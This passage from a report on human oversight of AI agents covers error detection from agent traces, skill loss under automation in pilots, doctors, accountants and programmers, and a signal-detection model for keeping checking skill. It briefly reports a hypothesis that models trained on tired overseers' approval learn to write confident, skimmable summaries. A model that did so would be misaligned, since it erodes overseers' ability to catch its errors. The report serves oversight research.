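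With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a moderate improvement, and a different design might do better. But the study probably also overstates how well people can check an agent from traces, because participants could use the browser freely and many did the task themselves. The researchers think this may have evened out the results for the two designs. Participants may therefore have caught some errors by redoing the task or looking at the website, which they couldn't do if the service no longer had an interface for people. A useful next experiment would give people the same tasks and traces but block the browser for half of them.

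If 1% of tasks are wrong and an overseer reading traces catches 13 in 24 errors, the sampling formula gives 552 traces to read for a 95% chance of noticing an error. An overseer who redid the tasks perfectly would need to redo 299. Reading the traces might still be quicker, since reading one usually takes less time than doing the task. But the formula assumes that every error has some chance of being noticed. If the agent misread the invoice and the trace contains only the misread figure, the overseer has no chance of noticing the error, however many traces they read. A clerk who redoes the payment from the original invoice can find this error the first time it turns up in the sample.

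Watching the agent live has a similar mix of benefits and drawbacks. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, had people supervise an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes or hidden information. They could see the agent's screen and take over. They avoided more of the tricks than the agent did alone, but they focused too narrowly on parts of the screen and found the work mentally tiring. This supervision also relied on a screen, which an agent that works through an API doesn't need.

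Targeted questions look more promising, but the agent has to notice a problem before it can ask about it. In the aquarium task, the agent had failed to find the youth price, so it could have asked whether to estimate it, which would have exposed the most common error. The pizza order is a harder case because the agent's log recorded three items, and an agent that relied on the log would have had no reason to ask. An agent that is sure the figure on the invoice is 10,000 would have no reason to ask either.

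A company can avoid this problem by having fixed rules trigger the questions, rather than the agent's own doubts. The payment system could stop any payment that is more than twice the supplier's usual amount and ask the clerk to type in the total from the original invoice before seeing the agent's figure. The clerk would then redo only the step that matters. This takes less than a minute and would catch the payment of 10,000, if the clerk still gets the invoice and knows which total to read.

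## How much skill people lose when automation does the work

A clerk who has spent years approving an agent's payments may no longer know which total on an invoice to pay, and one hired after the agent arrived may never have learned. Nobody seems to have studied people who oversee AI agents for long enough to find out whether this happens. The evidence on skill loss comes mostly from airline pilots, who have used autopilots for decades, and from doctors, accountants and programmers.

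### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised this worry about industrial plant operators long before AI agents. Designers automate whatever they can, often because they consider operators unreliable, and leave the operators to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary work because something has already gone wrong, but automation has left the operators with less practice.

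The argument covers three separate problems: lost skill, lost awareness of the current situation, and undue trust in the machine.

Skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An experienced operator who has only watched the process for a long time may become a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also come to understand a process only by working on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

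Even a perfectly skilled operator can be unaware of what is happening now. Operators who ran a process by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from the automation has no time for this and must decide with very little information.

Operators who trust a system may not check it, even when they have the skill and information to do so. Bainbridge argued that people do not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

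A clerk who approves a payment of 10,000 on an invoice for 1,000 might have done so for any of three reasons. The clerk may have forgotten which total is payable, may understand invoices but not know what this supplier usually charges after a year without dealing with it, or may know all this and have clicked "approve" without opening the invoice. Training would help a clerk who has forgotten how invoices work, but not one who never opens them.

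Bainbridge also noted that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, even a fully skilled person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. This matters little for a single payment, because the clerk can work out the right amount, but it matters a great deal when an agent has spent a day tracing an error through a company's accounts.

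### How well pilots fly by hand

Bainbridge's paper was mostly argument, and aviation researchers later tested parts of it. For the doctoral thesis *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline in a simulator with one engine shut down. They had no autopilot, no automatic throttle and no flight director, the display that shows a pilot which way to steer. They made an approach in a crosswind, could not see the runway at the decision height, and had to climb away.

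An examiner rated 78% of the pilots as flying to the standard the airline wanted, and the other 22% as tolerable but notably weaker. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their speed more steadily during the approach (a correlation of −0.44 between the number of approaches and the variation in speed). The number of hand-flown approaches ranged from none to ten. Total flying hours made no significant difference.

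Some of the other results may be due to chance. Ebbatson's tables list 74 measures of performance, so at the usual 5% threshold about four would appear linked to any measure of experience by chance alone. Recent manual approaches were linked to 12 of them, and long-term manual experience to only six. The result for speed is stronger and probably real. But it does not prove that practice was the cause, because good pilots may choose to fly by hand more often, as Ebbatson recognised.

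Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had a larger sample of 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. The sample had equal numbers of short-haul captains, short-haul first officers, long-haul captains and long-haul first officers. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and spend most of each one on autopilot, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Fleet type predicted performance better than any other factor, and recent practice again mattered more than total experience or time since flight school.

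Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots with different amounts of automation switched on, and reported the results in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, had kept most of their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls, although only two of them ever practised with all the aids off.

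The two results can both be true because the studies measured performance differently. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, such as being more than 10 knots off the assigned speed or 300 feet off the assigned altitude. Haslbeck and Hoermann compared average deviations from the approach path. A pilot's average deviation can grow without any error large enough for Casner and colleagues to have counted.

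The pilots' thinking skills held up much less well than their hand control. Casner and colleagues also had them navigate without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and directs it to each point on the route in turn. All 16 had trained in this older method, but none still practised it. Seven misjudged where to break off the approach. Six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one of the 16 completed the flight without an error of this kind.

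These pilots could still operate the old navigation equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Similarly, a clerk may remember how to fill in the payment form but forget to check whether a credit note has changed the amount.

Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who had never used the automation, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. But their results match those of a 1971 experiment they describe, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept their hand skills surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of a flight got significantly worse.

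*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) casts doubt on how well hand skills survive. In the study, 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation and performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. Overall, the aviation studies suggest that well-learned physical skills decline somewhat, while the ability to keep track of a task and work out the next step can decline more seriously.

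### Noticing a fault and resolving it

An overseer mostly needs to detect errors rather than fly the plane, and one part of the experiment by Casner and colleagues tested pilots' ability to detect them. Without telling the pilots, the researchers switched off the system that announces instrument failures. They then made the pilot's altimeter and heading indicator give wrong readings, and later blocked the sensors so that every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong. The copilot was working with the researchers and gave no advice.

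| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not take the obvious next step of checking the other altimeter or heading indicator, both of which were working. All five who did not check the other altimeter strayed from their altitude. The airspeed failure was harder because no reliable reading was available, and half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before resolving the failure.

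A clerk might therefore still be able to spot an odd payment after losing the ability to determine whether it is wrong. For example, the clerk may say that a payment of 10,000 to a small supplier looks strange. But if the clerk then reads only the agent's explanation and not the invoice, the payment will go through. An overseer who wants to know whether a clerk can still check payments should look at what the clerk does after becoming suspicious.

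The results also suggest that close attention may protect these skills. Every two minutes or so, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots who more often thought about things other than the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and struggled longer with the airspeed failure. A correlation among 16 pilots can't show which came first. Pilots may forget how to navigate because they stop following the computer's work, or they may stop following it because they no longer understand it well.

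In *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a newer study funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) compared three groups of eight pilots: one group was current, one had not flown for 6 to 12 months, and one had not flown for 12 to 24 months. All 24 flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles. With time away, knowledge of how the automated systems work and interact seemed to fade more than basic knowledge of flight controls and engines. The ability to gather information and make estimates also seemed to fade more than the ability to plan.

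That is a problem for oversight, because an overseer needs to understand the system. But not flying is different from flying with automation, and time away from flying did not explain every weakness. Half of the pilots had trouble programming a holding pattern, and current pilots did no better than the others. A poor result on a test of checking skill may therefore mean that the person was never good at that part of the job.

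Regulators take the loss of skill seriously, though neither the American nor the European guidance is binding. The FAA says in *Flightpath Management* (2022) that every pilot should be "fully capable" of flying the aircraft by hand. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency warns in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) that constant use of automation does not maintain manual skill and could weaken it. The agency is more cautious than the FAA about letting pilots practise on normal flights. Massy-Beresford and Broderick report in *ICAO Study* that a study group of the International Civil Aviation Organization also found many pilots too reliant on automation.

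Airlines may not know how large the problem is. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports a survey of just over 20 airlines in which 30% admitted that they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots fly by hand. We can't conclude much about airlines in general from such a small sample. But unlike airlines, which test their pilots regularly, few companies test whether their clerks can still read an invoice.

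### The colonoscopy dispute

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. Researchers usually measure performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Colonoscopy is closer to a clerk's job than flying is, because the doctor has to spot something wrong in a picture that looks mostly normal.

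AI software helps doctors during colonoscopies while it is on. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. The dispute is about how well doctors work without the software once they are used to it.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true fall could be small.

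Okumura, Kudo, Ide and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no such decline at a Japanese centre that had put AI in half of its examination rooms. They matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it, then tracked the doctors' results with a running total that shows whether performance is rising or falling. In examinations without AI, doctors who started with a high detection rate improved, and those who started with a low one showed no significant change.

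| | Polish study | Japanese study |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Four centres, 19 doctors | One centre |
| Period | Three months before AI and three months after | Three years, 2021 to 2023 |
| Examinations without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 2,356 after matching |
| Comparison | Detection rate before and after AI arrived | Trend in detection over time, with and without AI |
| Result without AI | Detection fell | Detection held steady or improved |

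Both results could be correct. Doctors might do worse in the first few months, when the software is new, and recover later. The Japanese centre may also have trained or supervised its doctors differently.

In the Polish comparison, anything else that changed at the centres that winter could have lowered detection. Zhou points out that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. It is also unclear how patients came to be in the later group. The centres may have been busier too. If they used AI in about half of the later examinations, they did about 1,300 in total, including the 648 without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier period.

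The fall is harder to dismiss because the later group of patients had more men. Doctors find adenomas more often in men, so detection should have risen slightly. But detection of advanced adenomas did not change, so any skill the doctors lost seems to have been mostly in finding less dangerous growths.

Two letters in February 2026 raised a different disagreement. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that the Japanese doctors had found more large adenomas and more cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggested that the software distracts doctors by pointing them to trivial growths, which would be a problem with attention while the AI is on rather than a loss of skill.

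Okumura's group answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the matching missed. The cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, and the software mainly helps with small growths. The same doctors had also worked in rooms with and without AI, so skill they had gained with AI might explain some of their success without it.

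The figures in the reply suggest that part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. The reply gives cancer rates of 1.8% without AI (31 cases) and 0.7% with it (16 cases), but 31 cases among 2,356 patients would be 1.3%. The percentages fit better as shares of all the growths found, and AI increases that total by finding more small ones. Per patient, serious precancerous growths were almost equally common in the two groups (79 and 72), but cancers were still nearly twice as common without AI.

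Neither study settles whether AI causes doctors to lose skill, because neither compared its doctors with similar ones who never used AI. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to work with AI and others to work without it, then compare how well both groups perform without it. Doctors in both studies also kept doing many examinations without AI. A clerk whose company gives every payment to an agent gets no such practice, so even the Japanese result is weak evidence that the clerk would keep their skill.

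### An accounting firm that stopped using its software

The case closest to the clerk's comes from an accounting firm studied in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023). The firm had relied for years on software to handle its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. When it stopped using the software, its accountants had to do the work themselves again and found that they no longer understood it well enough.

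Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a loop in which accountants relied on software, lost skill and then had to rely on it even more. Because the software worked, the accountants became complacent. They paid less attention to what it was doing, stopped keeping up their own knowledge and checked its results less carefully. Managers became complacent too, and neither group recognised the loss of skill while the software was running.

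This study covers one firm, and it reconstructs events from what people said instead of testing the accountants before and after. It is still useful evidence because the accountants remained responsible for the results throughout. Their clients and managers would have assumed that a qualified person was checking the software's work, but the firm had lost this check and found out only when it tried to manage without the software.

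### Skills that never form

All these people had learned to do the work by hand. Someone who starts a job when an agent already does the work may not get the chance. Bainbridge expected this to be a problem for later generations of operators, and experiments with AI now give some idea of how it happens.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 programmers completed a task with a code library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average and the others scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors in code (debugging), which is the skill a person needs to check an AI's code.

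People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better in the quiz than those who simply had it write the code. But people chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn in the first place. The experiment was also short, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a few weeks on the job.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people who had received AI help gave up more easily and did worse once they had to work alone. Persistence matters for checking, because an overseer who finds a puzzling entry has to keep looking until it makes sense. But people who give up soon after losing a helpful tool may do so partly out of frustration, and this is not the same as losing a skill over several years.

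AI can sometimes help people learn. The reply from Okumura's group cites a study by Orzeszko and colleagues (2025), which concluded that trainees who used detection software early in their training later performed better colonoscopies. The software shows trainees what a growth looks like, but they still have to examine the bowel themselves. A programmer has much less to do when an assistant writes the code, and a new clerk has almost nothing to learn from when an agent handles the whole payment and reports that it has finished.

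### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that people who supervise agents do less of the underlying work, so their skill and judgement fade. Supervisors also lose track of what the agent is doing and get used to approving its requests. As a result, they are least prepared for the rare cases that matter most.

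Mitchell and colleagues add a potential feedback loop that Bainbridge could not have foreseen. Developers often train and evaluate models using people's approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, a model may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next overseer even less careful. This is plausible, but they present no data showing that it has happened.

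The paper reviews earlier research and contains no new experiment, so its claim depends on studies like the ones above. Most of those studies tested whether people could do a task, and few tested whether people could detect errors.

| Evidence | Doing the task | Detecting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ebbatson; Haslbeck and Hoermann | Recent practice went with better hand flying | Not tested |
| Casner and colleagues | Hand control mostly intact, navigation poor | Nearly all noticed faults, but fewer cross-checked |
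| Lubold and colleagues | Some knowledge faded after time away | Not tested separately |
| Polish and Japanese colonoscopy studies | Conflicting results on finding growths without AI | Not tested for errors made by the AI |
| Accounting firm | Staff struggled when the software was gone | Staff had checked its results less, but nobody tested them |
| Shen and Tamkin | AI users learned less about a new library | Largest gap on debugging questions |

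There is fairly strong evidence that people get worse at work they no longer do, especially work that requires them to keep track of a situation. The evidence that they also get worse at detecting errors is much weaker. The claim by Mitchell and colleagues would need a study that measured how well people caught an automated system's mistakes before they began supervising it and again after years of doing so, and no study in the table did this.

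Early evidence suggests that people who write essays with a language model show weaker connections between brain regions. This is little evidence of lost skill, because we would expect less brain activity while a tool does the work, whether or not the person has lost any ability.

In their slogan, Mitchell and colleagues also blame oversight for a loss of skill that may come from a lack of practice. A clerk who redoes 50 payments a month from the original invoices is practising while overseeing the agent, but one who clicks "approve" 300 times a day oversees it only in name and gets no practice. The pilots who kept their minds on the flight made fewer errors, which suggests that some kinds of supervision may preserve skill. Mitchell and colleagues seem to accept this, since they recommend that overseers regularly do the task without AI.

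Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including the claim that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but say an explanation is useful only to someone who can still judge it. In experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a better-organised trace barely improved accuracy, which supports this reply.

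The objection about adaptation deserves more weight than it gets. People can learn where a particular agent tends to fail, and an experienced clerk might know that it often misreads handwritten invoices. But people learn this only if they find out about the mistakes. A clerk who approves a wrong payment and never hears about it will conclude that the agent was right and trust it a little more next time.

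## Measuring and keeping enough skill to check

Clerks who rarely hear about the errors they miss cannot judge their own skill, so the company has to test them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes how to measure checking skill, a person's ability to detect a given kind of error without the usual automated help. It also works out how much of this skill an organisation needs. The work is mostly theory and contains no new measurements of people, but a company could estimate the paper's main quantities from test results and training records.

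Suppose the company adds an automated checker that compares each of the agent's payments with the invoice and gives the clerk a score for how suspicious the payment looks. Then the checker's vendor has a long outage, or the largest supplier switches to an invoice layout the checker can't read. The agent keeps making payments, so the clerks have to find the errors without the checker, and the company needs to know how many they would find.

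### Hits, false alarms and *d*′

A test has to measure both the clerk's hit rate (the share of faulty payments the clerk flags) and false-alarm rate (the share of correct payments the clerk flags).

Suppose one clerk flags 80% of faulty payments and 40% of correct ones, while another flags 60% of faulty payments and 5% of correct ones. The first clerk catches more errors, but the second is better at telling faulty payments from correct ones and could catch more errors just by becoming more suspicious.

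Gan and Gan separate skill from suspicion with a standard method from psychology, signal detection theory. Imagine that every payment leaves the clerk with some level of suspicion. Correct payments usually leave a little and faulty ones usually leave more, but the levels vary within each group along a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. The clerk flags every payment above some cut-off. Lowering the cut-off produces more hits and more false alarms, but the distance between the centres of the two curves stays the same. That distance, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), is called *d*′, or "d-prime":

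*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so *z*(50%) is 0. 5% lies below −1.645, so *z*(5%) is −1.645. In Excel, the function is NORM.S.INV. The first clerk has a *d*′ of about 1.1 and the second about 1.9.

Now take a team that detects 50% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%, in a company that wants 90%.

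| | The team now | What the company wants |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| *z*(hit rate) | 0 | 1.282 |
| *z*(false-alarm rate) | −1.645 | −1.645 |
| *d*′ (calculated before rounding) | 1.645 | 2.926 |
| *d*′ squared | 2.71 | 8.56 |
| Skill, after subtracting a baseline of 0.25 | 2.46 | 8.31 |

The last two rows depend on the square of *d*′, which Gan and Gan use because the squared values for independent sources of evidence add up. If the squared value is 2.71 for the clerks alone and 6.25 for the checker alone, it should be 8.96 for clerks who make full use of the checker. The square root of 8.96 is 2.99, which corresponds to detecting 91% of errors at 5% false alarms.

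The baseline covers what people could detect without training for the task. They might still notice a payment to a supplier nobody has heard of. In the example, they would detect about 13% of errors, which gives a squared *d*′ of 0.25.

The team therefore has a skill of 2.46 and needs 8.31, about 3.4 times as much. Going from 50% to 90% takes more than a proportional increase in skill because the errors still getting through are the hardest to tell from correct payments.

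### How a better checker can leave people less skilled

Keeping people skilled costs money, because a clerk who prepares payments by hand is slower than the agent. Practice is worth paying for as long as it prevents errors that would cost the company more. When the checker already catches nearly everything, a little more human skill prevents very few errors. By the formula above, raising the team's skill from 2.46 to 3.46 would increase detection by nearly 7 percentage points alongside a weak checker (squared *d*′ of 2.25), but by only about 0.1 percentage points alongside a strong one (squared *d*′ of 16).

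So the company has a reason to cut practice when it buys the strong checker. This can happen without carelessness, because the managers in the model know that skill will fade and accept it.

Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in how good their checkers are. In each case the checker works for a long time and then fails.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill | Detection with the checker | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
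|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In the model, an organisation with a strong checker misses fewer than 1% of errors on a normal day and nearly 80% on the first day without the checker. The organisation starts retraining at once, so after ten periods the gap between its miss rate and that of an organisation with a weak checker shrinks to about six percentage points. Nobody has measured such rates in a real organisation.

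The strong checker is still the better choice by most measures. Over a long history that includes the failures, an organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for one with the weak checker. During failures alone, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful it would be to miss many errors close together. A company could instead require that its people always be able to detect at least half the errors. In the simulation, this would raise costs by about 15% with the strong checker. It would not raise them with the other two checkers, which already leave people with enough skill.

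All three organisations bear the full harm of the errors they miss. Many companies don't, because some of the harm falls on customers or suppliers. With the medium checker, an organisation that bore only 30% of the harm would keep a skill of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and would detect 23% of errors when the checker first failed.

### Assumptions behind the simulation

The numbers in Gan and Gan's simulation are illustrative. People lose 15% of their skill every period, and a period has no fixed length. The checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, in stretches averaging about eight periods, and provides no information during them. Practice and training start to help in the next period. The false-alarm rate stays at 5%.

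A failure rate of one in five is high for a commercial service. If failures were rarer, the organisation would have even less reason to keep people skilled, though it would also need their skill less often.

The simulation also assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working, which may be optimistic. A supplier's new invoice layout could cause the agent to make more errors and the checker to fail at the same time. Clerks would then have more errors to catch without the checker's help, and a company that had planned for equal error rates would have kept too little skill.

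The central result, that a better checker leads to less human skill, requires that the checker and the clerk can substitute for each other. A tool that finds the relevant clause in a contract but leaves a person to interpret it might make an experienced person more valuable, and the company would then want to keep more skill. The result can also fail when a company allows a false alarm rate below about 2.3% and detects well under half the errors, because more evidence from either the checker or the clerk can then make the other's evidence more useful. Even with so few false alarms, the result holds if the checker can detect at least half the errors with only untrained people beside it.

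The clerks must also contribute while the checker is working. If they mattered only when it failed, a better checker would not by itself make their skill less valuable. If the clerks and the checker tend to miss the same errors, their scores can't be added as they are in the model.

The most important assumption is that skill fades without practice. The evidence for this is stronger for doing a task than for detecting errors in it. If a few hours of training a year were enough to maintain clerks' skill, the company could buy the better checker and lose very little.

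### The reserve needed before retraining helps

A company may plan to retrain its clerks if the checker fails. Retraining won't help with the payments they have to check before it takes effect, and their skill may keep fading in the meantime.

Suppose the company requires a skill level of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and training started on the day of the failure first helps four periods later. The clerks have to get through the first period and the next three with the skill they already have. If they start with exactly 1, they fall to 0.9 after one period, which is already too low, and to 0.729 after three. To still have 1 after three periods, they need a starting amount *S* such that *S* × 0.9³ = 1, so *S* = 1/0.9³, or about 1.372.

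In general, if people keep a share *q* of their skill each period and training takes *L* periods to help, the company needs skill equal to the required level divided by *q*<sup>*L* − 1</sup>. The table shows how quickly this amount grows.

| Skill lost per period | Training helps after 2 periods | After 4 periods | After 8 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.43 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.37 | 2.09 |
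| 15% | 1.18 | 1.63 | 3.12 |

*Starting skill needed for each unit of required skill.*

The company that wants its clerks to detect 90% of errors needs them to start at a skill level of 11.4, rather than 8.31, if skill falls 10% per period and the delay is four periods. At 11.4, they would detect about 96% of errors on the first day. If they started at 8.31, they would detect about 81% by the fourth period.

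The calculation is deliberately cautious. Clerks who check payments by hand during the failure are practising, which may slow or stop the loss of skill. The company also needs less if people already in training will finish in time, or if the checker comes back sooner. Staff turnover can change the result either way, because clerks who leave take skill with them and experienced hires bring some.

A company choosing a checker should ask how often outages happen and how long the longest have lasted, because a vendor's uptime figure doesn't show either. Two checkers can both work 80% of the time, one with frequent short outages and the other with rare long ones. Short outages may end before the clerks' skill has faded much.

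The company can also lower the skill clerks need by having them flag more payments during a failure. If it accepts a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, clerks need a skill of 4.26 instead of 8.31 to detect 90% of errors. With 6,000 payments a month, nearly all of them correct, about 1,200 correct payments would need a second look instead of about 300. Other measures, such as delaying payments until the checker is back, can reduce the need for skill further.

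### A test with planted errors

The company first has to decide which errors the clerks must catch, because a person can be good at spotting a wrong total and poor at spotting changed bank details. It also has to decide what information the clerks would have during a failure. If the most likely cause of failure is a new invoice layout, the test should use unfamiliar layouts.

Counting the people assigned to checking does not show whether there is enough of each skill that checking requires. Gan and Gan give an example from ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Submissions rose by about 60% between 2024 and 2025, and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make the decisions, rose by only 32%, so each had more papers to handle.

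The test cases should be new to the clerks, and somebody else must have established the right answer to each. Real errors are usually too rare to fill a test. If 1% of payments are wrong, the company would have to verify about 10,000 payments to find 100 faulty ones. The company can more easily take payments it has already verified and plant errors in some of them, for example by changing 1,000 to 10,000. Such a test measures only how well clerks catch the kinds of errors somebody thought to plant.

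The clerks then judge each case without the checker, and the company records hits and false alarms. It should also record how long they take, because *d*′ doesn't measure speed and an error found after the money has gone is found too late. Testing the same clerks on other cases with the checker on shows how much the checker adds.

A clerk who spends four minutes on each payment would need more than 13 hours to complete a test with 100 faulty and 100 correct payments, and the result would still be rough. For the team that detects half the errors, the standard error of *d*′ would be about 0.25, so the true *d*′ probably lies within about 0.5 of the measured 1.645. At 5% false alarms, that range corresponds to detecting between 31% and 69% of errors. Adding 300 correct payments would reduce the standard error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarms, which are rare.

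This is precise enough to show that a team is far below a 90% target, but not whether it has got slightly worse since the last test. In the simulation, the team would lose 0.37 of its skill in one period without practice, while the standard error of the squared score is about 0.8. By the same approximation, each test would need more than 3,000 cases of each kind to distinguish a loss that small from chance. A company can get closer to detecting small losses by pooling many clerks' results or waiting longer between tests.

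Repeating the test is still worthwhile because it shows how fast skill fades in this job and whether training restores it. The company needs to record how many payments each clerk prepares by hand between tests, since job titles and course attendance don't show this. It should also allow for chance errors in the scores, which make skill seem to fade faster than it does. Gan and Gan suggest scoring two halves of each test separately and using one half to correct for the errors in the other.

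The same cases can test the checker. If its *d*′ falls on recent invoices, it has started to miss things, perhaps without an error message. The checker's score can also show whether people use it well. Clerks who score 2.71 alone and have a checker that scores 6.25 should reach 8.96 together. If they reach only 7, they may be missing the same errors as the checker or deferring to it when they should not. A checker that only says "pass" or "fail" would also cause part of the gap, because it gives the clerk less information than a graded score.

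The test will probably overstate how well the clerks catch errors in their ordinary work, because half the payments in it are faulty, and people who know this look harder than people who expect one error in a hundred. Mixing planted errors into the ordinary day's work would be more realistic, but it would take much longer, and the company would need a reliable way to stop the planted payments before they went out.

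### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

Some industries already require people to keep in practice. US federal regulations (eCFR, *Subpart F—Licenses*) require a reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to stay active. That is a little over a tenth of a full-time job. An operator who works less must complete 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before working alone again.

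Operators must also pass a practical test every year and a written exam in each training cycle, which lasts up to two years. The rules list 27 operations and faults that operators must practise if they apply to the plant. They must practise twelve of these every year, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power. A plant can replace the list with its own training programme if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves it.

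The shift minimum alone would do little to preserve skill, because an operator could meet it by spending 56 quiet hours watching an automated plant, the kind of work that Bainbridge thought would let skill fade. The rules are useful as a model because they also require practice with simulated faults and a yearly test. It would be risky to copy the provision that gives senior operators credit for directing somebody else at the controls, since a head clerk who only directs may lose the ability to read an invoice.

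The NRC's rules for a new type of reactor licence, published in March 2026, set no minimum number of shifts that operators must work. Under eCFR's *§ 53.780 Training, examination, and proficiency program*, each plant designs its own programme for keeping operators proficient and has the NRC approve it, and operators take an exam at least every 24 months. This allows a plant to base the amount of practice on the performance it needs, but it takes an inspector more work to spot a programme that is too weak than a missed shift.

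The older rules may change too, so anyone who borrows the shift minimum should check that it is still in force. NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) lists operator licensing rules among those under revision. Hale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) reported in September that the proposal would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date for the final version. The NRC has also approved narrower inspections of how plants requalify their operators, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

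Aviation has a simpler rule. Gan and Gan report that to serve on a type of aircraft, a US airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in it in the previous 90 days. This is easy to count, but it covers only part of the job. The pilots Casner and colleagues tested had the most trouble navigating without the computer, and three landings would not have helped much with that.

In January 2013 the FAA also issued an alert that encouraged but did not require airlines to include manual flying in training and normal flights, citing an increase in handling errors. Three years later, an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who relied on automation kept up their manual flying, and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew by hand. The FAA therefore could not know whether its advice had worked.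 A company that tells its clerks to process some payments by hand now and then will have the same problem unless it counts those payments.

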